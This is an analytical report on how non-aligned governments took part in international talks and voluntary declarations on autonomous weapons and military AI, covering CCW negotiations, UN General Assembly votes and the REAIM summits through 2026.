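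### What non-aligned governments asked for

Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. By 2020 about thirty governments had done so, roughly two-thirds of them members of the Non-Aligned Movement. The movement's joint position dates from March 2018, when Venezuela submitted a working paper to the expert group on the movement's behalf. The paper called for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and held that people must keep control over these weapons. Non-aligned leaders repeated the call for a treaty at their summits in Baku in 2019 and Kampala in 2024.

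India belongs to the movement too, and has opposed a treaty for most of that time. Its diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that a new treaty would be premature, and that the CCW, with its consensus rule, is the right place to discuss them. India is developing military AI and expects to be among the countries that can build such weapons. Fear of India largely explains Pakistan's position. Pakistan argues that humanitarian law is not enough, because autonomous weapons could also make a crisis between two nuclear-armed neighbours harder to control. In 2023 it submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument.

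The most detailed text from the non-aligned side is a draft Protocol VI to the CCW, which fourteen states put forward in May 2023. Nine are members of the Non-Aligned Movement: Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The other five, Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Uruguay, are observers. Nigeria signed the CCW but never ratified it, so it could not vote for or block the protocol it helped to write.

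The United States offered a rival text that same year, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The table compares the two with the chair's rolling text as it stood in 2025.

| Issue | Fourteen-state draft protocol | Draft articles of the US and six partners | Chair's rolling text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous weapons, lethal or not | Weapons that use lethal force with no further action by an operator | "Lethal" autonomous weapons |
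| Prohibition | Weapons that people cannot keep under meaningful human control | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those designed to attack civilians | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully |
| Human control | A general duty to keep meaningful human control | No separate duty, but feasible precautions under a responsible command | "Context-appropriate" human judgement and control |
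| Legal form | Binding protocol | Open | Open |

The American draft and the draft protocol have more in common than their sponsors' speeches suggest. Both call for some weapons to be illegal and for commanders to limit their use of the rest, for example by restricting the targets, area and length of an operation. They differ on what makes a weapon illegal.

The American draft and the draft protocol would probably treat some weapons differently. Suppose a drone hunts for military lorries for twelve hours, adjusts its search as it goes, and cannot be recalled. Nobody could responsibly send it over a town, but it might never endanger a civilian over an empty desert crossed only by an enemy column. Under the American draft, a state could build the drone because it has a lawful use, but would have to judge each mission separately. The draft protocol would probably make it illegal everywhere because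 of the lack of control.

The American prohibition adds little, since a weapon that no one can use lawfully is already unlawful. Downs and colleagues would call it shallow, because its sponsors would not have to change much to comply. Its word "feasible" comes from Protocol I, and British and American delegates had worked to include it there. The draft protocol is deeper, but its term "meaningful" is vague in the way Franck warned about. Two states could sign it and disagree about whether a person with ten seconds to cancel an attack has meaningful control. The chair's term "context-appropriate" is even vaguer, which is presumably why the group tolerated it for so long.

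### Regional conferences

Regional meetings gave small foreign ministries that could not follow every session in Geneva another way to take part. On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a Latin American and Caribbean conference on autonomous weapons, and more than thirty countries endorsed its closing Belén Communiqué, according to SGI, a Buddhist peace organisation. That September, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration at a meeting in Trinidad and Tobago. West African governments issued a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. All three texts called for a legally binding instrument.

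These meetings reached states that are not parties to the CCW, including Ghana, Trinidad and Tobago, and most other members of the Caribbean Community. Officials at the meetings could discuss what autonomous weapons might mean for countries whose main security problems are smuggling and armed gangs or, in West Africa, insurgents who might one day buy such weapons. This looks much like the localisation that Acharya described in Southeast Asia. It also resembles the African seminars of 1997, after which African delegations arrived at the landmine conference in Oslo with a common position.

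It is hard to find any effect of the conferences on the text of the draft protocol. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone both sponsored it, and Costa Rica did so less than three months after hosting its conference, so the meeting may have helped to recruit co-sponsors. But the wording came from governments that already wanted a treaty. The conferences probably achieved most at the UN in New York. SGI quotes Stop Killer Robots crediting campaigners who pressed governments, at the UN and in capitals, to support the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons later that year.

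### Votes in the General Assembly

Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, and a majority decides. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued for moving the subject there because this would include states outside the CCW and let them raise ethics, human rights, proliferation and the risk of an arms race, which the Geneva talks had largely neglected. Austria led the resolutions. They pass first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all members, and then in the full Assembly. The table lists votes for and against, and abstentions.

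| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 |
| 2024 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 |
| 2025 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee backed a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, Løvold reports.

The vote totals have barely changed in four years, so they don't show the growth in support for a treaty. So many states could vote for the resolutions because they were mild. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it created consultations in New York that brought all states into the talks "for the first time" (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The consultations took place in May 2025. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution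 on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the 2025 one.

Non-aligned states make up most of the supporters and, at least at the start, most of the sceptics. When the First Committee voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed it, the United Nations record shows. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Nine of those thirteen states (69%) belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. Another sixteen UN members did not vote. Depending on how many of them belong to the movement, it supplied between 94 and 110 of the 164 votes in favour, or 57 to 67%. The movement includes about 62% of UN members, so its members were about as likely as other states to support the resolution.

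The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the final vote as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. These totals allow only a minimum estimate of non-aligned support. Even if every state that opposed, abstained or did not vote had been non-aligned, the movement's members would still have cast about 90 of the 164 votes in favour.

The exceptions reflect the interests and ties of particular states. India had a weapons programme and a position to defend, and moved to an abstention in 2024. Mali and Niger both had military governments that were turning to Russia for support, and in early 2024 they announced that they were leaving the West African bloc, three months before it met in Freetown. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates buy advanced arms and can pay for more. With such varied members, the movement could agree on a paper asking for a treaty, but it could not deliver the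 votes of the members who mattered most to that treaty.

### Before the conference

By autumn 2026, a wider group of states was leading the push for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the expert group negotiate a protocol in 25 days during 2027 and submit it to that year's meeting of the parties (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Of the seven, only Panama is a full member of the Non-Aligned Movement, while Brazil and Mexico are observers. On 22 October, a coalition of fifty states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

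The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, released a milder draft that gave negotiators until 2028 to finish a "draft protocol". Peru had sponsored the fourteen-state text in 2023, so a supporter of a strict treaty was now drafting the conference's most important decision. Everything that followed started from his draft, which normally puts the drafter in a strong position.

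### The week of 16 November

On the first morning, Russia objected to the long-established practice of letting observer organisations speak. Its main target was the European Union, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute held up the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and delegates later did much of the drafting behind closed doors.

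Deen reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that Secretary-General António Guterres urged the parties in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Pakistan's delegate told the conference that it faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, and a dozen states preferred the one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots reached its count of 98 at about this point.

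The text then went through at least seven versions. Løvold gives them in order, and the table follows that account.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", all in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, adding rules "where appropriate" |
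| Friday night | A plain "protocol" |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later still | The same, without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

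The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The 2 a.m. version dropped the treaty and included only a commitment to negotiations on limits of some kind. Russia reportedly rejected both the negotiations and the limits, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations". The words Guterres had asked for on the first day were gone by 3:30 a.m., and the conference closed shortly before 5 a.m.

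JURIST reports that, under the draft final document, the expert group will end its two years of work by recommending either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can still refuse a protocol at that point.

Participants describe this outcome differently. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward" and said that consensus had ruled out a treaty mandate. Switzerland itself had supported negotiations, telling the parties in 2025 that the rolling text was a suitable basis for them and that the CCW was the best forum. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be half full or half empty. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators said that the deal was better than nothing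 and showed that UN disarmament could still function. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The United States preferred voluntary norms and did not want a treaty, so the final wording suited it. Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It cited its 2024 paper, which argued that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and keep to consensus. Campaigners complained that both governments got what they wanted, which is hard to dispute because neither said it wanted more. Campaigners tend to treat the two as a single obstacle, although by Løvold's own account Russia made the objections that removed "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night.

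### Did open membership or the veto weaken the mandate?

The expert group's mandates have moved somewhat towards an instrument. In 2021 the parties asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations (2022)). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for an instrument. This shift is the best evidence for Thöni's view, but it took five years even though a majority favoured binding rules, and the instrument may not be binding.

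The broad membership had produced the majority for a protocol, and in the November week that majority weakened the text to bring in Russia and the United States. Critics of inclusive drafting would expect reluctant newcomers to cause this weakening. But Russia and the United States would attend any serious forum on weapons, so a smaller conference that included them and kept the veto would have had the same result.

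A vote would probably have given a different result, even if some of the campaign's 98 states are not parties. In August the campaign counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the group's text, of which 66 were parties (Stop Killer Robots (2026)). If the proportion was similar in November, about 90 parties supported or were open to a treaty. That would have met the two-thirds rule even if the other 38 had all voted against. If ten of the 90 had abstained, the mandate would still have passed by 80 to 38, one vote more than it needed. It would then have gone ahead without Russia and perhaps without the United States, much as the landmine treaty began.

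India's position complicates any account that blames only the two great powers. India voted against a mild resolution in 2023 and might have blocked a protocol in 2026 if Russia had given way, as might some of the Gulf states. Under consensus, a state that expects Russia to object can stay silent and keep its standing among its non-aligned friends, so the outcome doesn't show how many parties were relieved by it. Consensus therefore serves some non-aligned states while it frustrates most of them. Similarly, the two-thirds rule protected the great powers in 1977 only because five members of the movement abstained on the weapons committee.

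The majority also chose its concessions, since no rule obliged it to accept the half-past-three wording. It could have let the conference fail and taken Schialer's draft to the General Assembly, as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. It had the votes there, although a resolution that only asks for views attracts more votes than one that opens treaty negotiations. Staying in the CCW keeps the most heavily armed states in the talks, and many governments evidently thought this worth two more years. Løvold has concluded instead that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere.

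## How have non-aligned states responded to voluntary declarations on military AI?

During the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a few governments wrote voluntary declarations on military AI as a whole, including targeting support software. Only ten of the Non-Aligned Movement's roughly 120 members have endorsed the latest one, even though it should be easy to accept because it is not binding. By comparison, about 65 have joined the CCW, which is a binding treaty. When the UN General Assembly voted on military AI in 2025, at least 98 members of the movement voted in favour.

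### The American declaration

The United States drafted its declaration before seeking supporters. It presented a draft at the REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join in "implementing international norms", the engineering institution IET reported. Washington then revised the draft and in November announced the first endorsers of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The endorsers accept that military AI must be accountable "within a responsible human chain of command and control". According to the South China Morning Post, the declaration contains ten measures for putting such principles into practice.

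A Pentagon news report by Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, put the number of endorsers that month at 47. Most were American allies. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) mentions three non-aligned endorsers, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. A few other non-aligned states, such as Morocco, Liberia and Malawi, also joined, so about one endorser in six was non-aligned. China and India did not endorse.

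The February draft committed states to keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington dropped this clause from the November text, perhaps because most of the governments it hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons.

The declaration remains open, but its future is doubtful because the American government has since turned against international talks on military AI. It refused to endorse the 2026 REAIM text, voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject and stayed away from the UN meeting that followed.

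### Three summits and ten consultations

The Netherlands organised the first REAIM summit with South Korea. About eighty governments attended, and some twenty had not endorsed the closing "Call to Action" when the meeting ended, Courthouse News reported. Just Security counts 57 states that endorsed the text, including China, the United States and every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

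Before the second summit, the Dutch and South Korean governments held five regional consultations in the first half of 2024. Singapore, Türkiye and Kenya each co-hosted one, Chile and Costa Rica co-hosted another, and the one for Europe and North America was online. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute attended all five. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) lists the questions put to governments, from the main dangers in each region to what kind of agreement they wanted. South Korea then wrote the "Blueprint for Action" and hosted the Seoul summit in September, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore.

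The organisers repeated the exercise in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, with Pakistan and Kenya among the co-hosts. The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the "Pathways to Action".

Governments could comment during the consultations, but the summit's host still drafted the text. Afina (2026) reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that several governments told the organisers in 2025 they wanted to see the first draft much earlier. A few had commented on the Blueprint online and valued the chance, while a few others first saw it at the Seoul summit. A diplomat who receives a finished text on the day of the summit cannot get several ministries at home to approve it in time. The Latin American and Caribbean consultation for the 2026 summit took place on 8 and 9 December, eight weeks before the text was due.

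### Human control, legal review and nuclear command

The table compares the four texts on three points.

| Text | Human control | Legal review of weapons | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Human chain of command, "appropriate care" by personnel | Appropriate steps, "such as legal reviews" | Nothing |
| Call to Action, 2023 | Human oversight, people stay accountable | Nothing | Nothing |
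| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on judgement and control over the use of force | Encourages effective review procedures | Human control over all actions critical to nuclear use |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Decision-support software should support and not replace human judgement | States should conduct reviews | Nothing |

The summit texts became stricter on legal review. REAIM's *Call to Action* (2023) does not mention it, and endorsers of the Blueprint only encourage "effective legal review procedures", according to The Readable's *Full statement* (2024). REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) directs endorsers to carry out the reviews. But Article 36 of Protocol I already requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and 42 of the 45 states that endorsed the 2026 text are parties, all but Pakistan, Singapore and Türkiye.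 Even for those three, the clause adds little, because it asks only for reviews "consistent with applicable international legal obligations" and national law.

The change on human control is harder to judge. The Blueprint mentions human control over the use of force, but the 2026 text replaces the phrase with a list of factors for deciding how much people should be involved, including the setting, the system's abilities, and the operator's training and fatigue. Participants in the 2025 consultations had asked whether "pressing a button" could count as a human decision. None of the three summit texts includes an answer, so each endorsing government can decide for itself.

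The nuclear clause that Washington had removed from its own declaration reappeared in Seoul almost word for word, with an added reference to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. It was gone by the Coruña summit. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls this unsurprising, because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they use them. But the United States and Britain had both accepted the clause in Seoul, so this reluctance cannot be the whole explanation.

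Afina's second report suggests another reason why the nuclear clause was removed. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments had objected to the Blueprint because mentioning nuclear weapons at all might seem to legitimise them. A treaty bans the weapons from their region, and many governments there support the global ban. Officials from other regions wanted REAIM to do more on AI and nuclear weapons, and some thought progress on the subject would be easy. If the Spanish hosts removed the clause to meet the Latin American objection, consultation weakened the text to satisfy governments that wanted a stricter rule. The hosts have not explained the change, and only three Latin American states (Chile, Ecuador and Panama) endorsed the result.

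The influence of the consultations is clearer in the passages on help for poorer countries. The Call to Action refers only briefly to developing countries. The Blueprint commits its supporters to cooperate on training and expertise, and the 2026 text adds regional centres, technology cooperation and a recognition of "existing asymmetries". The Blueprint also has a clause on keeping dangerous military AI from irresponsible actors, provided the controls do not block fair access to AI for civilian purposes. Developing countries had pressed for a similar balance in the chemical weapons talks. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance strongly encourages states to join environmental treaties, but the REAIM texts provide no money and no body to distribute it.

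### Who endorsed

Counts of the A Coruña declaration's signatories differ because governments kept adding their names. By the end of the summit, 35 of the 85 governments present had signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45.

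| Text | Who wrote it | Endorsers or votes | Non-aligned | China, India, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | 47 | About one in six | Only the United States |
| Call to Action, 2023 | The Netherlands, with South Korea | 57 | At most 20 | China and the United States |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | South Korea, after five consultations | 61 | At most 25 | Only the United States |
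| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Spain, after five more | 45 | 10 (22%) | None |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | The Netherlands and South Korea | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | 98 to 114 (59 to 68%) | United States against |

The reported totals for The Hague and Seoul do not include the endorsers' names, so the table gives upper limits on the number of non-aligned endorsers. These limits assume that the 35 governments outside the Non-Aligned Movement that endorsed the 2026 text had also endorsed the earlier ones. Seven other NATO members missing from the 2026 list probably endorsed the Seoul Blueprint too, which would leave at most 18 non-aligned endorsers in Seoul.

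About 48% of governments outside the Non-Aligned Movement endorsed the 2026 text, compared with 8% of its members. Nairobi hosted a consultation in both rounds, yet only four of Africa's 54 states (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) endorsed the text. Morocco was the only Arab state to do so.

The great powers that withheld endorsement had different reasons. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint. Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that officials in Seoul described the Blueprint as the more "action-oriented" text. China's choice fits the view of Downs and colleagues that states leave as a text becomes more demanding, although the Blueprint demanded little. The United States endorsed both texts but declined the third under a new administration. India has endorsed none of the three.

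### Why governments joined or stayed out

Afina's two reports give the fullest account of governments' reasons. They group opinions by region and seldom name a country, so some of the reasons may come from states outside the Non-Aligned Movement. Governments also tend to give organisers their more polite reasons.

Many of the objections concerned the forum. Governments in every region wanted formal negotiations between states to stay in the United Nations, where they know the rules of procedure and every member has a seat. Some feared that a text written elsewhere would later shape commitments they had no part in making. Small foreign ministries preferred to use their limited money and staff for the UN talks. Some officials saw REAIM as a Western project and suspected double standards, and a few wanted to know how the hosts chose whom to invite.

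The voluntary form deterred some governments. A state with advanced AI could endorse a text and then apply it as it liked, while a state without such AI would make the same promises and get nothing in return. Participants complained that the earlier texts neglected the gap between countries that make the technology and countries that buy it. Buyers worried about what recourse they would have if an imported system failed, since their courts might have no power over a foreign supplier. In the African consultation of 2024, officials wanted local AI systems so that their countries would depend less on Western technology.

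Governments also disagreed about the word "responsible". Some thought international talks should try to stop AI from making armed forces more lethal, and feared that rules for responsible use would make military AI seem acceptable. Others believed that modern warfare required a responsible government to adopt AI, provided its use was lawful. Some Latin American officials were wary of prohibitions because armed groups might use AI while government police and soldiers could not.

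Some governments stayed out for administrative reasons. Several had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international one first. Others had no ministry in charge of the subject, or had two ministries that received separate invitations and then disagreed. Delegates had trouble getting visas, and the summits were held mainly in English. A state that did not endorse a declaration may therefore have no objection to its text. Many governments that declined the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations.

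Non-aligned states that joined valued the chance to meet companies as well as other governments, which the UN's formal meetings seldom offer. African participants welcomed the attention to armed groups that might acquire AI. Governments that already had a national policy found it easier to tell whether they agreed with the declarations.

At least four non-aligned endorsers of the 2026 REAIM text also want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Ecuador, Panama and the Philippines sponsored the draft protocol of 2023, and Pakistan had called for a ban ten years earlier. These governments evidently do not regard a voluntary text as a substitute for a treaty. The other six non-aligned sponsors of the draft protocol, including Colombia, Nigeria and Peru, did not endorse the REAIM text, so states that wanted a treaty were divided over the voluntary one.

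### The General Assembly takes up the subject

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started REAIM, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain. The first passed in December 2024 with about 160 votes, including that of the United States. It led to the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which summarises the views governments submitted. The second, in December 2025, had more than sixty co-sponsors, according to a United Nations transcript.

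The second resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. According to United Nations records, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Six of these ten states belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and another 16 UN members did not vote, so between 98 and 114 non-aligned states voted in favour. India either voted in favour or did not vote.

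The resolution required very little. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva in 2026 and write a factual summary for the Assembly. The American delegation still said the resolution risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global system of rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

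UN members met from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the meeting reached no agreement beyond a general feeling that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states spend the following months working out possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. There is no draft text yet and no mandate to negotiate one. REAIM's future is also unsettled, as no government had announced a fourth summit by late February 2026.

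Non-aligned states probably supplied most of the votes for a separate, stricter resolution that the General Assembly's First Committee adopted in autumn 2025. It demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained when it reached the full Assembly. Three of those states, India, Pakistan and North Korea, are non-aligned. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which partly addresses the Latin American worry about legitimising them.

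Neither an Assembly resolution of this kind nor a REAIM text binds states. The states with nuclear weapons did not vote for the demand and can ignore it. In Seoul, by contrast, the United States and Britain accepted a similar clause in a text that at most 25 non-aligned states endorsed.

### Did consultation win support?

Wider consultation did not consistently bring the REAIM texts more support. Their endorsements rose from 57 to 61 after the first five consultations, then fell to 45 after the next five. The A Coruña text attracted a larger share of non-aligned states than the American declaration, 22% against roughly 17%, but the difference is only two or three governments.

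The 2026 total probably fell for reasons that had little to do with the drafting. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). The Spanish list supports their account. Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing, including the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The last four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. The summit also took place months later than planned, and RSIS thinks governments lost interest in the meantime.

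Hosting a meeting is much more closely associated with endorsement than attending one. The four non-aligned states that hosted a consultation or co-hosted the Seoul summit (Singapore, Kenya, Chile and Pakistan) all endorsed the 2026 text, compared with only six of the other 116 or so members. Governments that offer to host were probably already interested, so this does not prove that hosting gave them a sense of ownership. Costa Rica, only an observer in the movement, co-hosted the Santiago consultation but did not endorse the text.

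Alliance ties with the United States explain less than one might expect about which states endorsed the 2026 text. Pakistan, Morocco, the Philippines and Kenya endorsed it, and all four are major non-NATO allies, a status that brings easier access to American arms. Egypt, Jordan, Thailand and Colombia have the same status and did not endorse. The United States opposed the text, so its allies had no reason to endorse it as a favour. Alliance ties are a more plausible explanation for support of the 2023 declaration, since the United States wrote it and asked for signatures.

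The largest gap in support is between the REAIM texts and the Assembly resolution, which had the same sponsors. One explanation is that non-aligned governments trust the United Nations and want a formal say, as they told Afina. But voting also takes less effort than endorsing, because diplomats in New York already vote on dozens of disarmament resolutions each autumn, while an endorsement needs someone at home to start the paperwork. The resolution also called mainly for a meeting. Weak wording cannot fully explain the gap, though, because the nuclear resolution was stricter than anything in the REAIM texts and still won almost twice as many votes as the Blueprint had endorsers. Seats and votes for everyone seem to matter more to these governments than invitations to comment, although no available figures separate that preference from the ease of voting.

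### Effects on national policy

Officials at the 2025 consultations credited REAIM with changes at home. African participants described new national AI strategies, many begun in 2024 or 2025, and saw the 2024 consultations as one cause. Other governments said the summit texts had helped them write guidelines for their armed forces or improve their legal reviews of weapons.

This testimony comes from officials speaking at meetings that REAIM's organisers convened, and South Korea and Spain paid for the report that records it. The African strategies could have been prompted by either Nairobi or the African Union, and their timing fits both explanations. In 2024 many African governments were waiting for the Union's continental AI strategy, adopted that July, so that they could build it into their own policies.

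There is no well-documented case of a government cancelling a weapon, rewriting a manual or refusing a purchase because it had endorsed one of these texts. An endorsement commits a government to little. The United States endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint, but neither text forbids its continued use of the Maven Smart System, which helped its forces find targets in Iran early in 2026.

Having a national policy probably also makes governments more likely to endorse a declaration. Governments with a policy told the organisers that it had made endorsement easier, and governments without one gave the lack of a policy as a reason for waiting.

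## How far does the older record apply to military AI, and which drafting methods does it favour?

Most of the governments that wrote the landmine ban wanted one before the negotiations began, so their quick ratification is weak evidence that drafting it changed their minds. Political scientists have the same problem when they study whether joining a treaty changes what a state does. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Because only the sick people take it, comparing the two groups' health afterwards cannot show whether the drug works.

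Von Stein studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Beth Simmons had found that states which made this promise were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. But von Stein found that the share of states with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signing, so much of the improvement came before the promise. She concluded that the legal promise itself added little. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states that already behave well and still hold them to that behaviour later.

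This problem arises twice in research on drafting, because governments first choose which talks to attend and how many people to send, and later choose whether to join the resulting agreement.

Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, come closest to a direct test. For 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, they used the size of each state's mission to the UN in New York as a rough measure of how far it could take part. States with larger missions were more likely to sign but no more likely to ratify. For 13 prominent treaties, they also collected the size of each state's delegation at the talks. Each extra delegate raised the chance of signing by 1.5% to 5.3%. The effect on ratification disappeared once they allowed for differences such as wealth and democracy.

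They suggest that diplomats grow attached to a text they helped write and feel bound to the colleagues with whom they traded concessions, so they urge their governments to sign. The ministries and parliaments that decide on ratification don't have this attachment. This fits the record of Egypt, Morocco and Pakistan, which signed the 1977 Protocols but ratified them late or never.

The New York measure is close to a measure of national power, since the two have a correlation of 0.86. The delegation counts are better, with a correlation of 0.21, but they cover few treaties. One of Elsig and Milewicz's own examples also suggests a simpler cause. In the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, which covers trade in genetically modified organisms, Brazil's deputy negotiator was pleased with an article that the delegation had hesitated to propose and that matched its instructions almost word for word.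 Brazil liked the content, and presumably would have liked it as much if it had not attended the talks.

### What a better test would need

The weapons treaties and the two Protocols are too few to separate the effect of participation in drafting from other differences, such as the usefulness of the weapon or the help on offer. Nor can we know what treaty a narrower group would have written. Defeated drafts are a partial substitute. Schialer's proposal of October 2026 gives a fair idea of what most CCW parties would have accepted without the veto, but not of how many would have ratified it.

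Comparing articles within one treaty would remove many of the differences. For each article of Protocol I, a researcher could record which states spoke for it, spoke against it or were absent from the debate, then check which of them later entered a reservation to it or put it in their military manuals. Because this compares each government with itself, its general attitude to the law of war would not bias the result. States may still have sponsored the articles they already liked, but the conference timetable might help with that problem. Several committees met at once, so delegations of two or three people missed some debates only because they could not attend them all.

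Mantilla also found that Third World attendance was thinner in 1975, the year to which Committee III had left the hardest articles on civilians, those on proportionality and precautions. Comparing these articles with earlier ones would not isolate the effect of attendance, because the 1975 articles were also the most disputed and the American and Soviet delegations had begun private talks in the meantime.

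A change forced by outside events provides more useful evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve summaries of climate science line by line, had to move most of its approval meetings online during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024), in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, compared these meetings with the in-person round of 2013-14. One meeting took place in person in both rounds, which let them subtract changes unrelated to the format, such as rising interest in the climate. Delegations grew by about two people on average. Thirty-one governments that had missed the earlier round took part, although 18 others dropped out.

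Larger delegations normally spoke more often, but this pattern did not hold for countries in the time zones furthest from Europe, whose delegates were often working in the middle of the night. Bayer and colleagues did not study whether newcomers took up the results more fully. Their work does show that counting only the names on an attendance list overstates participation.

Control over the text needs to be measured separately. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) uses governments' written comments on a draft IPCC summary to see which of them tried to shape it. The same approach would suit the talks on autonomous weapons, where the chair took comments and issued many versions of the text. It would miss informal conversations between governments, which were probably most of what mattered on the last night in November.

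### Software that inspectors cannot easily see

Even a reliable finding about landmines might not carry over to military AI, because compliance is harder to verify. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, and a doctor can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet. But a drone's wreckage looks much the same whether a person or its software approved its last attack, and an update can quickly change what a drone does.

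States also inspect each other less than they used to. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

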